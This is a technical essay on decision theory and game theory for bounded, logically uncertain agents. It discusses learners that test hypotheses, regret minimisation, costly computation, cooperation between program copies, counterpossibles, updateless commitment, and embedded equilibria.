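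The learner does need slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise some hypothesis could compute the learner's choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The learner would never follow this recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis, and the second condition would fail. This is diagonalisation again, and it means the learner, unlike a player with a reflective oracle, can't be one of its own hypotheses.

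### Digits of pi and a self-defeating offer

In one of the theory's examples, the learner chooses each round between a known amount x, which varies by round, and a bet. In round t, the bet pays the binary digit of pi in position 2ᵗ. If the learner can't predict these digits, it should take the bet when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2.

Two kinds of hypothesis are enough for the learner to learn this. One always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. Its promises are always accurate, so from some round on, the learner's estimate must be at least x. The other always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. When the learner tests it, the bet pays 1/2 on average, so its record improves by about 0.01 per test and the learner can't go on rejecting it. The same is true for any promise below 1/2. In the long run, the learner must therefore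 estimate at least x or 1/2, whichever is higher. Because it can't overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires choosing correctly in almost every round. If x alternates between 0.4 and 0.7, for example, always betting earns an average of 0.5 per round and never betting earns 0.55, but the learner comes to earn 0.6.

The same theorem covers matching pennies against an opponent who plays remote digits of pi. The learner eventually earns at least 1/2 per round, as in the game's equilibrium, but it can't act sensibly from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues say their theory provides no guidance for a single bet on a single digit, a limit it shares with logical induction.

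In the second example, the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, the environment predicts the player's choice. One option gives a certain reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the player's program, run on this same problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise.

A logically omniscient player who always takes the better option cannot exist here, because it would know what its own program will choose and then choose otherwise. If it knew that it would take the certain 1/2, it would also know that the other option is worth 1, so it would take that instead. If it knew that it would take the other option, that option would be worth nothing, so it would take the certain 1/2.

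The learner avoids this problem. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always right, so the learner's estimate must eventually stay at 1/2 or more. Suppose another hypothesis recommends the other option and predicts a reward of 1. To test it, the learner has to choose that option, which then pays nothing, so the hypothesis's record falls by 1 with every test. The learner ends up taking the certain 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

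This is a good answer to the difficulty that diagonalisation raised, where the right prediction depends on what the player concludes. The learner checks only which promises have held up when it acted on them. It doesn't need to settle what the other option is "really" worth, which matters only if one assumes the player could have chosen differently while the environment stayed the same.

### Two learners in the same game

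When two of these learners play each other, each treats the game as a series of separate choices, and the theory allows many outcomes. The main result compares *correlated strategy profiles*, which are probability distributions over combinations of moves, with each player's *pure-strategy maximin* payoff, the most a player can guarantee by committing to one move. This payoff is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 in the stag hunt and 0 in matching pennies.

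Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any correlated profile that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two learners, each meeting both conditions, whose moves settle into frequencies arbitrarily close to that profile. This is true whatever hypotheses the learners have to consider. Conversely, any two such learners average at least their maximin payoffs in the long run if their hypotheses include the simplest ones, such as "hunt hare and get 3".

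Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2, which is more than 1, so two learners can come to cooperate almost all the time. Following the proof's construction, suppose the learners share a random schedule that none of their hypotheses can predict. In 98% of rounds, both cooperate and neither tests anything. The other 2% are test rounds, split evenly between the learners. In its own test rounds, a learner cooperates half the time and defects half the time, each time testing hypotheses that recommend that move, while the other learner always defects. Both learners always estimate a payoff of 1.9. (The payoffs here go up to 3, but dividing them all by 3 would bring them into the theory's range.)

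The hypothesis "defect and get 3" now does badly. The learner tests it only when the other player is also defecting, so each test yields 1 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 2. No test yields more than 1, so every hypothesis that keeps predicting more than 1.9 fails, even "cooperate and get 2", which would be right in most rounds. The learner doesn't have to test hypotheses that predict 1.9 or less, because they don't exceed its own estimate. Each learner earns 1.985 a round, so its estimate of 1.9 is not too high. Both conditions are therefore met, and with fewer test rounds the rate of cooperation can be made arbitrarily close to 100%.

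This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but these learners care only about the current round, so fear of later punishment doesn't affect their choices. Instead, the defections in the test rounds give every hypothesis that recommends defecting a poor record. In some games, the learners can also reach a wider range of outcomes than the folk theorem allows. In endlessly repeated matching pennies, either player can secure an average of 1/2 by tossing coins, so no equilibrium gives anyone less. For the learners, the minimum average is 0, so a pair of them could settle on the first player winning 90% of the time.

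### Learners that minimise regret

Most theories of learning in games use a different standard, *regret*, the gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by following the best of its advisers throughout. A learner does well by this standard if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. The calculation holds the other player's moves fixed. After a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation, a learner has a regret of 1,000, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 3 instead of 2 each round. Learners that minimise regret therefore come to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so do players who best-respond to the frequencies of each other's past moves.

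Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising one's reward. In their example, a learner chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. A learner certain to choose the first option gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because the second would have paid 1. A learner certain to choose the second gets only 1/4 but has no regret.

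They also dislike having to assume that the learner can toss coins its environment can't predict. Without such coins, no learner can keep regret low in problems like the Simplified Adversarial Offer. They concede that artificial agents can nearly always toss such coins in practice, so this complaint is more philosophical than practical. The complaint about reward seems stronger, because in a game with another reasoner, the environment does respond to predictions of the player. When regret minimisers settle down, they settle on something like an equilibrium, which some theorists take as support for equilibrium play. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld replies that the definition of regret already contains the idea of Nash equilibrium.

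Logical inductors that choose moves using their own prices behave more like regret minimisers. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a forum post, argues that inductors of similar strength approach a correlated equilibrium if each comes to believe that its own move gives no information about the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. According to the post, the result can fail if one inductor is strong enough to predict the other. A commenter asked whether the condition about beliefs holds in any interesting case, such as when the players are perfectly symmetric.

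The post also describes how accidents of learning could determine the outcome. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose one inductor has a rich trader whose bets make swerving look bad on even days, and the other has a similar trader for odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern may well survive after both traders lose their money, because a driver who goes straight on the wrong day crashes. The post presents this as plausible but does not prove it.

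### Which outcome the learners reach

The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues shows what suitable pairs of learners *can* do, and the pair in its proof share a schedule that coordinates their tests and defections. The theorem doesn't establish how two learners will behave if nobody designed them for each other. Oesterheld told Filan that he was still unsure what the right conclusion was.

The easiest case is two exact copies of a learner playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because they run identical auctions, a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins both at once and never gets more than 1. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating gets 2, so the copies come to cooperate. Cooperation breaks down if hypotheses in one auction can recommend defecting at times unrelated to what happens in the other, for instance based on a pixel in the corner of a camera image. Such a hypothesis will sometimes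 recommend defecting while the other player cooperates, which earns it 3. Under suitable assumptions, the learners then end up at a Nash equilibrium.

Even small differences, such as listing the hypotheses in another order, make it hard to predict which of these outcomes will occur. In Oesterheld's experiments, the learners generally came to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and included no strategy for coordinating across the two auctions. One could design auctions that make coordination easier, perhaps by letting hypotheses request tests in the same rounds as the other learner's tests.

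In one respect, the theory supports claim (c) about as well as a supporter could hope, because the learner needs no concept of equilibrium and no special treatment of other players. It handles a game by the same rule it uses for betting on pi. But the rule doesn't determine the outcome. In the stag hunt it is compatible with any feasible pair of average payoffs above 3, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma with nearly full cooperation as well as with defection. The outcome depends on when each learner tests what, which the two conditions barely constrain. The problem of selecting an equilibrium therefore becomes one of selecting a way to learn. Somebody who wants their learner to cooperate with a stranger's learner has to choose a testing schedule, and the best choice depends on the stranger's schedule.

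### When computing costs something

Oesterheld and colleagues limit how much a learner can compute, whereas Halpern and Pass let computation reduce a player's payoff. In their games, each player chooses a machine, meaning a program that may make random choices, and the player's payoff depends on both the moves and the complexity of the machines' calculations. In their introductory example, a single player is asked whether a long number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computing is free, the player should always work out the answer. If it isn't, working out the answer for a long enough number costs more than the extra dollar it would earn, so the player should decline.

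With such costs, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that makes a definite move and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any given opponent, some definite move does at least as well as any mixture before the deduction, and the deduction for it is smaller by 1. So no player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make definite moves, at least one could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so that is not an equilibrium either. The same argument works if the deduction for randomising is only slightly larger.

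This doesn't conflict with Nash's theorem, which assumes that players can mix their moves for free. Halpern and Pass prove that if randomising is free, equilibria exist again under fairly mild conditions. But it isn't enough for only short calculations to be free. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps are free and that the machines have fair coins. A machine can toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This makes the three moves equally likely, but there is always some chance that the machine will need more than the 10,000 free steps. No machine that always stops in time can give each move a probability of exactly 1/3, because T tosses have 2ᵀ equally likely results, and 2ᵀ isn't divisible by 3.

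The failure is mild in this second version. A machine that stopped after ten pairs of tosses and played rock would be off by less than one part in a million, and two such machines would be in an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. In the first version, a player could gain 1 by not randomising, which is as much as a win is worth, so it would be hard to call that an approximate equilibrium.

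Charging players for computation can also create equilibria. In Halpern and Pass's example, two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. Each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. Without a charge, the only equilibrium outcome is constant defection. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires counting the rounds. If there are 50 rounds and each is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 at the start. A charge of 0.011 for the memory needed to count would exceed the gain, so tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass suggest testing whether this explains why people cooperate by showing them how many rounds remain and seeing whether they cooperate less.

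These games contain less logical uncertainty than one might expect. Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know how every machine behaves and how much running it reduces their payoff, and they subtract nothing for finding the best machine. In the prime-number game, a player's payoff is reduced for testing the number but not for deciding whether to test it. If that decision also reduced the payoff, the player would have to choose how long to spend on it, and the theory would need an account of what to do before one has finished deciding.

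The rock-paper-scissors example counts both for and against claim (c). This game has no equilibrium, so players cannot use a theory of equilibrium to settle what their uncertainty leaves open, which a critic of the claim says they need to do. A player with a definite credence about the opponent's machine can still choose the move that takes little computation and does best against it. But if the opponent reasons the same way about this player, at least one of them is wrong about the other.

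## Whether the other's move can be treated as independent of one's own

An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate if a remote digit of pi is even and defect if it is odd. The player may not know which it is, but the digit stays the same whatever the player does. If the opponent is instead running the player's own program, the player doesn't know the result of that calculation either, but the same calculation also determines the player's own move.

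The usual argument for defecting assumes that the opponent's probability of cooperating is the same whichever action the player picks. If the opponent's output is tied to the player's, cooperating can be the better choice.

### Cooperating with a similar program

Let q be the player's credence that the two programs will output the same move. A player who cooperates gets 2 if the moves match and 0 if they don't, so cooperating is worth 2q. A player who defects gets 1 if they match and 3 if they don't, so defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above 3/4.

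The opponent doesn't have to be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe one that makes the same move as the player 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. They also imagine an AI system playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers play whatever move they predict, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

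More generally, let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the player does, and d the probability that it cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2c and defecting 2d + 1, so cooperating is better when c − d is above 1/2. For the digit of pi, c and d are equal.

This affects the formula for an opponent's move, which gave a 0.64 probability of cooperation in the earlier example. Suppose the player is equally likely to make either move, and the opponent cooperates with probability 0.95 if the player cooperates and 0.33 if the player defects, which averages to 0.64. Cooperating is then worth 1.90 and defecting 1.66. If the probability were 0.64 whichever move the player made, defecting would be better. The player therefore needs to use the formula twice, once for each of its own possible moves.

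None of this refutes claim (a), that uncertainty about a known program's move is logical. Logical facts are often linked. For example, a digit of pi is even exactly when that digit plus one is odd, so learning either fact settles the other. The case of the copy is unusual because one of the linked facts is the player's own decision.

### Which probabilities should guide a choice

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. Soares and Fallenstein describe a standard way to do this using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The player cuts the arrows that lead into its own action, sets the action to "cooperate" or "defect", and follows the arrows that lead out. No arrow leads from one player's move to the other's, so the probability that the opponent cooperates is the same either way, and defecting is always better.

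Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis, who developed the theory, accepted this conclusion even for a player facing a perfect copy. They argued that the player's choice doesn't affect the copy's move, and that the player gets 1 more by defecting whichever move the copy makes. On their view, the probability that the moves match is a good forecast, but a player shouldn't choose an action to get good news about something the action doesn't affect.

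*Evidential decision theory* does use those forecasts, because it recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit argued in 1972 that, since two copies must make the same move, the real choice is between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

Logical decision theories, such as Dai's, give the same answer in another way. An agent using one considers what would happen if its algorithm output "cooperate" wherever anyone runs it. If both players run that algorithm, both would cooperate.

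The evidential and logical views can disagree. Suppose programmers in sunny towns tend to write cooperative programs, and a tournament pairs programs from the same town. A program's own cooperation is then evidence that its opponent will cooperate too, even if the two share no code. An evidential theorist would count that as a reason to cooperate, unless the program already had information identifying its town. A logical theorist wouldn't, because the opponent's program would output the same move whatever this one did.

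Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation between copies, which is hard to dispute if the aim is a high payoff. Neither copy can get the 3, because both make the same move. Causal decision theory gives the same advice to a programmer whose program will play both sides, because the programmer causes both moves. The dispute is about whether the program, once running, should reason as its programmer would have wanted. For programs that are merely similar, the answer also depends on how strongly their moves are connected, and people who agree about decision theory could easily disagree about that.

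### What would follow from a different output

Knowing what the opponent will do is different from knowing how its move depends on one's own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with definite moves, there are four possible patterns of dependence:

| The opponent | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 1 | Defect |
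| **Does the same as the player** | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| **Does the opposite** | 0 | 3 | Defect |

A player facing a copy knows that the third row applies without knowing either move. A player who knows only that the opponent will cooperate can't tell whether the opponent always cooperates or is a copy of a cooperative player. (FairBot, for example, never considers what its opponent would do if FairBot defected.)

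To use the table, a program has to consider what would happen if it output each move. But a deterministic program outputs only one move, so supposing that it outputs any other is contradictory. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions *counterpossibles*. If the program defects, then "this program cooperates" is a false mathematical statement, and any statement follows from it.

People seem able to reason about some impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve. This reasoning would still seem sensible after someone proved that P and NP are different.

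When we suppose that a program does something it doesn't do, it isn't clear which other facts should change too. For example, say a program cooperates if a certain digit of pi is even, and the digit is odd, so the program defects. If it had cooperated, would the digit have been even, or would the program have had different code? Most people would rather keep pi as it is. But the output of a copy of the program is as fixed as a digit of pi, and the logical argument for cooperating depends on letting that output change.

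Soares and Fallenstein examine two attempts to settle the question. The first extends causal diagrams by giving each algorithm its own node, with arrows to every move that the algorithm determines. In a game between two copies, setting that node to "cooperate" changes both moves. To draw the diagram, though, a player would have to recognise its own algorithm even if the opponent had written it in another programming language or disguised it. The opponent that matches the player's move 80% of the time is even harder to represent, because its move depends partly on the algorithm and partly on chance. The attempt also lacks a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects related algorithms, such as a program that relies on a rough model of the player.

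The second attempt uses proofs, so it needs no diagram. The program goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, searching for a proof that one of its moves would lead to each payoff. It makes the first move for which it finds such a proof. Against a copy of itself, it finds no proof that either move leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

This method can fail badly when it evaluates another program. Suppose the options "high", "medium" and "low" yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program always chooses "low". One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't choose "medium", and so can also prove "if it chooses medium, it gets 3". The method may therefore recommend "medium".

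When the method evaluates its own choice, the order of its search avoids the self-fulfilling proofs that could lead a program without this safeguard to take $1 over $10. The program first looks for proofs that a move leads to the best payoff. If arithmetic could prove that the program won't make some move, it could also prove that this move leads to the best payoff. The program would then either make that move, which is a contradiction, or make another that really does lead to the best payoff. But the method needs an idealised device that can determine whether a proof exists, and it doesn't help when a move gives only a probability of a good outcome.

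A natural repair is to calculate the expected payoff given that the program makes each move. But a player who is certain of its own move would have to divide by zero to evaluate the other move. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a better theory of logical uncertainty might help, but weren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists. Logical induction, which came later, lets an uncertain program condition on each move, but the program's credences about moves it almost never makes may be poor. For this reason, the learners that Oesterheld and colleagues describe have to keep testing such moves.

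The reduction thesis has a serious gap. A player with a complete set of credences about what every program *will* output may still not know what to do, because the player also needs to know what the other programs would output if its own output were different.

### When finding out is harmful

A player can also lose by working out too much, if the opponent predicts how the player will use the information. When the opponent doesn't anticipate what the player will learn, free information can't reduce the player's expected payoff, because the player can ignore it. In the earlier game of matching pennies, running both of the opponent's possible programs raised the player's probability of winning by 0.08.

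In *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both. In a variant called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the player has far more computing power than the predictor and can run the predictor's program to find out what it predicted.

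1. The player runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whichever it is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the player takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the player's program, but it can prove from the code that the player reasons this way.
4. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the player gets $1,000.

A player whose code makes it obvious that it will take only the opaque box gets $1 million, even if it is too slow to predict anything. The stronger player has no uncertainty left about the prediction, and does worse because it acts on what it knows. This is a problem for the idea that a player should always try to reduce its logical uncertainty, even if the predictor is simply rewarding bad choices, as a causal decision theorist can reply.

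Games between two programs can work the same way. In Chicken, let the drivers have these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first driver's program runs the second's and plays the best response. A programmer who knows this can submit a one-line program for the second driver that predicts nothing and always goes straight. The first program correctly predicts that the second will go straight, so it swerves and gets 1, while the second gets 3. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who can predict the opponent wins every time.

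Commenters under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discussed whether a powerful program could avoid yielding. One said that in a game against a program that could simulate people's decisions, they wouldn't swerve, because the program would foresee this and swerve itself. Another thought the program could crash on purpose into an opponent who goes straight only because they expect the program to yield. An opponent who foresaw the crash would have no reason to go straight.

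That would work only if the program could tell a calculating opponent from a stubborn one, even though both go straight. It would also have to go straight after proving that the opponent will, when swerving is worth 1 and going straight is worth nothing. To do so, it could not treat the opponent's move as settled, despite the proof.

### Committing before calculating

Updateless decision theory seems to offer a way out by having the player choose a *policy* before doing the calculations. A policy is a rule that gives a move for everything the player might learn. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the player could adopt the policy of taking only the opaque box whatever it later works out, and in Chicken, the policy of going straight. Demski points out that a player who does this can bully opponents who wait to see what others do, and can refuse to give in to bullies.

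When the uncertainty is logical, the proposal has the strange consequence that a player may have to pay for the sake of a case it knows to be contradictory. Suppose Dai's Omega uses a remote digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and otherwise paying $10,000 to a player it predicts would have paid. A player who hasn't computed the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, so if Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950. The player then computes the digit and finds that it is odd. To keep to the policy, the player has to pay $100 even though it now knows that an even digit would be a contradiction. With a coin, one can at least say that it could have landed the other way.

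A player also has to choose the policy using its earliest beliefs, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about these. Demski considers a version in which the player has a small, fixed amount of time to choose a policy before thinking further. The player can choose a policy of waiting, so an early choice needn't be bad. But it has to know how poor its early beliefs are, or it will commit when it should have waited.

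A more serious objection is that both players can do this. Suppose each driver in Chicken must decide whether to commit to going straight before learning anything about the other. If the other driver goes straight with probability s, going straight is worth 3(1 − s) and swerving is worth s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s, so committing to going straight is better when s is below 1/2. If both drivers start with a credence of 0.4 that the other will go straight, both commit and both get nothing. Each might have avoided the crash by looking at the other's program first, but if a driver is known to look, the other can commit to going straight and make that driver swerve.

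Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each player wants to understand how the other will respond to every policy it might adopt, but this conflicts with its aim of finishing first. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing a single move, but a player who wants the other to take its policy into account has to choose quickly and pick a policy simple enough to predict.

Demski still thinks it makes sense to choose a policy in advance when the uncertainty is empirical but not when it is logical, and is uncomfortable treating the two so differently because there may be no clean division between them. The reduction thesis makes this problem worse. If uncertainty about another player's program is logical, then choosing in advance is hardest to justify in games, where players have the most to gain by committing first. Demski suggests that players might instead learn when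 to act as if they had committed in advance, but doesn't specify how.

### Players who predict themselves

The November 2025 paper by Meulemans and colleagues builds dependence between players into a theory of learning. An ordinary Bayesian player has a prior over environments, which contain the other players and take the player's own actions as outside input. The *embedded* player instead has a prior over *universes*, which are programs or probability distributions that generate the player's whole history, including its own actions. It therefore predicts its own moves as well as everyone else's, and updates its beliefs after acting as well as after observing.

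In the paper's repeated games, moves made in the same round are not causally linked in any of these universes. The connection comes from the player's uncertainty about which universe it is in. If both players run the same program in some universes, the player's own cooperation is evidence for the ones where that program cooperates, and in those the opponent cooperates too. Beliefs with such connections are called *coupled*. If an embedded player's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about its environment, and it plans fully ahead, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian player.

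Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical players who don't know they are identical. Each player cares only about the current round and starts with some credence that the opponent is a copy. If the opponent is not a copy, the player assumes its program was drawn independently from the same prior as the player's own. Cooperating rather than defecting then raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by the player's current credence that the opponent is a copy. By the earlier rule, the player cooperates once that credence is above 1/2. If a non-copy is equally likely to make either move, this threshold corresponds to a 3/4 probability that the moves match.

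Suppose α is 0.3. By weight, 60% of the programs in the prior defect in the first round, and 40% defect in the first two rounds if the opponent does too. Both players defect in the first round. A copy was certain to match the player's defection, while an independent program had only a 0.6 chance of doing so, so each player's credence that it faces a copy rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42.

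After a second mutual defection it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.52. Having seen each other defect twice, both players cooperate from the third round on.

Identical players don't always end up cooperating. If α is 0.1 and 20% of the prior is on programs that defect forever against a constant defector, the credence levels off at about 0.36 and the two players never cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes supports a high α, because a universe with two copies of one program takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of similar length. They also prove that priors based on program length are coupled whatever the programming language, and that the coupling can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of player and environment. The coupling arises because a program for the whole universe can describe a shared part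 once and use it twice.

These results show that dependence between the players' moves isn't an arbitrary addition to a simplicity prior, but they don't show that it is strong enough for cooperation. A particular pair of different programs is much less probable than a pair of copies, but there are vastly more pairs of different programs, and their probabilities add up. The total probability that the two programs are copies depends on how many bits the programming language uses for an instruction like "use the same program again". A causal decision theorist could also accept coupled beliefs as the best way to *predict* an opponent, and still defect.

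Meulemans and colleagues think their approach avoids counterpossibles, such as asking what would follow if the player's program output a move that it doesn't. The player is unsure which program it is running, and asks which universes fit each move. This is an advantage early in the game. But if the player learns its own program well, it becomes nearly certain of its move, and its beliefs about the alternative depend on universes it has almost ruled out.

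The theory also leaves the problem of early commitment unsolved, because its players choose actions based on what they have already observed. Meulemans and colleagues set aside both the evidential theory that evaluates whole policies and a close relative of Dai's theory, partly because these are hard to state precisely for a sequence of decisions.

### Equilibrium without independence

The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. This may be the wrong test if the players' choices depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with two other tests, partly inspired by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of dependency equilibria.

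In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player responds best to its beliefs about how the others' moves depend on its move, and everything it expects to happen does happen. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the players also have the same beliefs about that dependence. These shared beliefs might reflect a common origin, such as shared genes, or a rule that both sides must run the same program.

Both definitions need beliefs about moves that nobody makes. The paper obtains them from a sequence of beliefs in which every move has positive probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such sequence gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, with ε shrinking towards zero. However small ε is, a player who defects should expect the other to defect. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the probability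 ε were instead assigned to this player defecting while the other cooperates, defecting would be worth 3 and would be the better move, even though this sequence also approaches certainty that both players cooperate.

A correlated equilibrium doesn't allow this kind of cooperation. The mediator's instructions correlate the players' moves, but a player considering disobeying assumes the other will still obey. An embedded player may expect the other's move to change if its own does.

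The convergence theorem resembles Kalai and Lehrer's and covers the same kind of repeated game. If each prior contains a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the player itself, and gives every finite history some probability, then play comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the players all have the same beliefs, play also approaches an embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs are uncoupled, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

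Much less can be guaranteed about players who don't know their payoffs in advance. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic strategies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Leike and colleagues' matching pennies players, who never departed from their patterns, were trapped in this way. Coupling could make such traps worse, because a player might take having done something unusual as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

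If the players do share an account of how their moves depend on each other, they can use it to settle questions that Nash equilibrium leaves open. Two stag hunters who are certain that their moves will match get 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so mutual hare-hunting is no longer an equilibrium. In Chicken, two drivers with the same certainty both swerve. This is the strongest support that any theory of dependence gives claim (c), because neither pair needs a further principle for choosing among equilibria.

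If the players don't share an account of how their moves depend on each other, allowing for dependence adds equilibria. In a game played once, a pair of definite moves can be a subjective embedded equilibrium whenever each player gets at least what it could guarantee by committing to a single move. Each player only has to believe that the other would respond to any change in the most damaging way. The same minimum applies to the learners of Oesterheld and colleagues. In the Stag Hunt it allows both players to hunt hare, and in Chicken it allows every outcome except the crash. Ordinary play may not correct the beliefs behind these outcomes, because two programs that cooperate in every round never see how the other responds to a defection.
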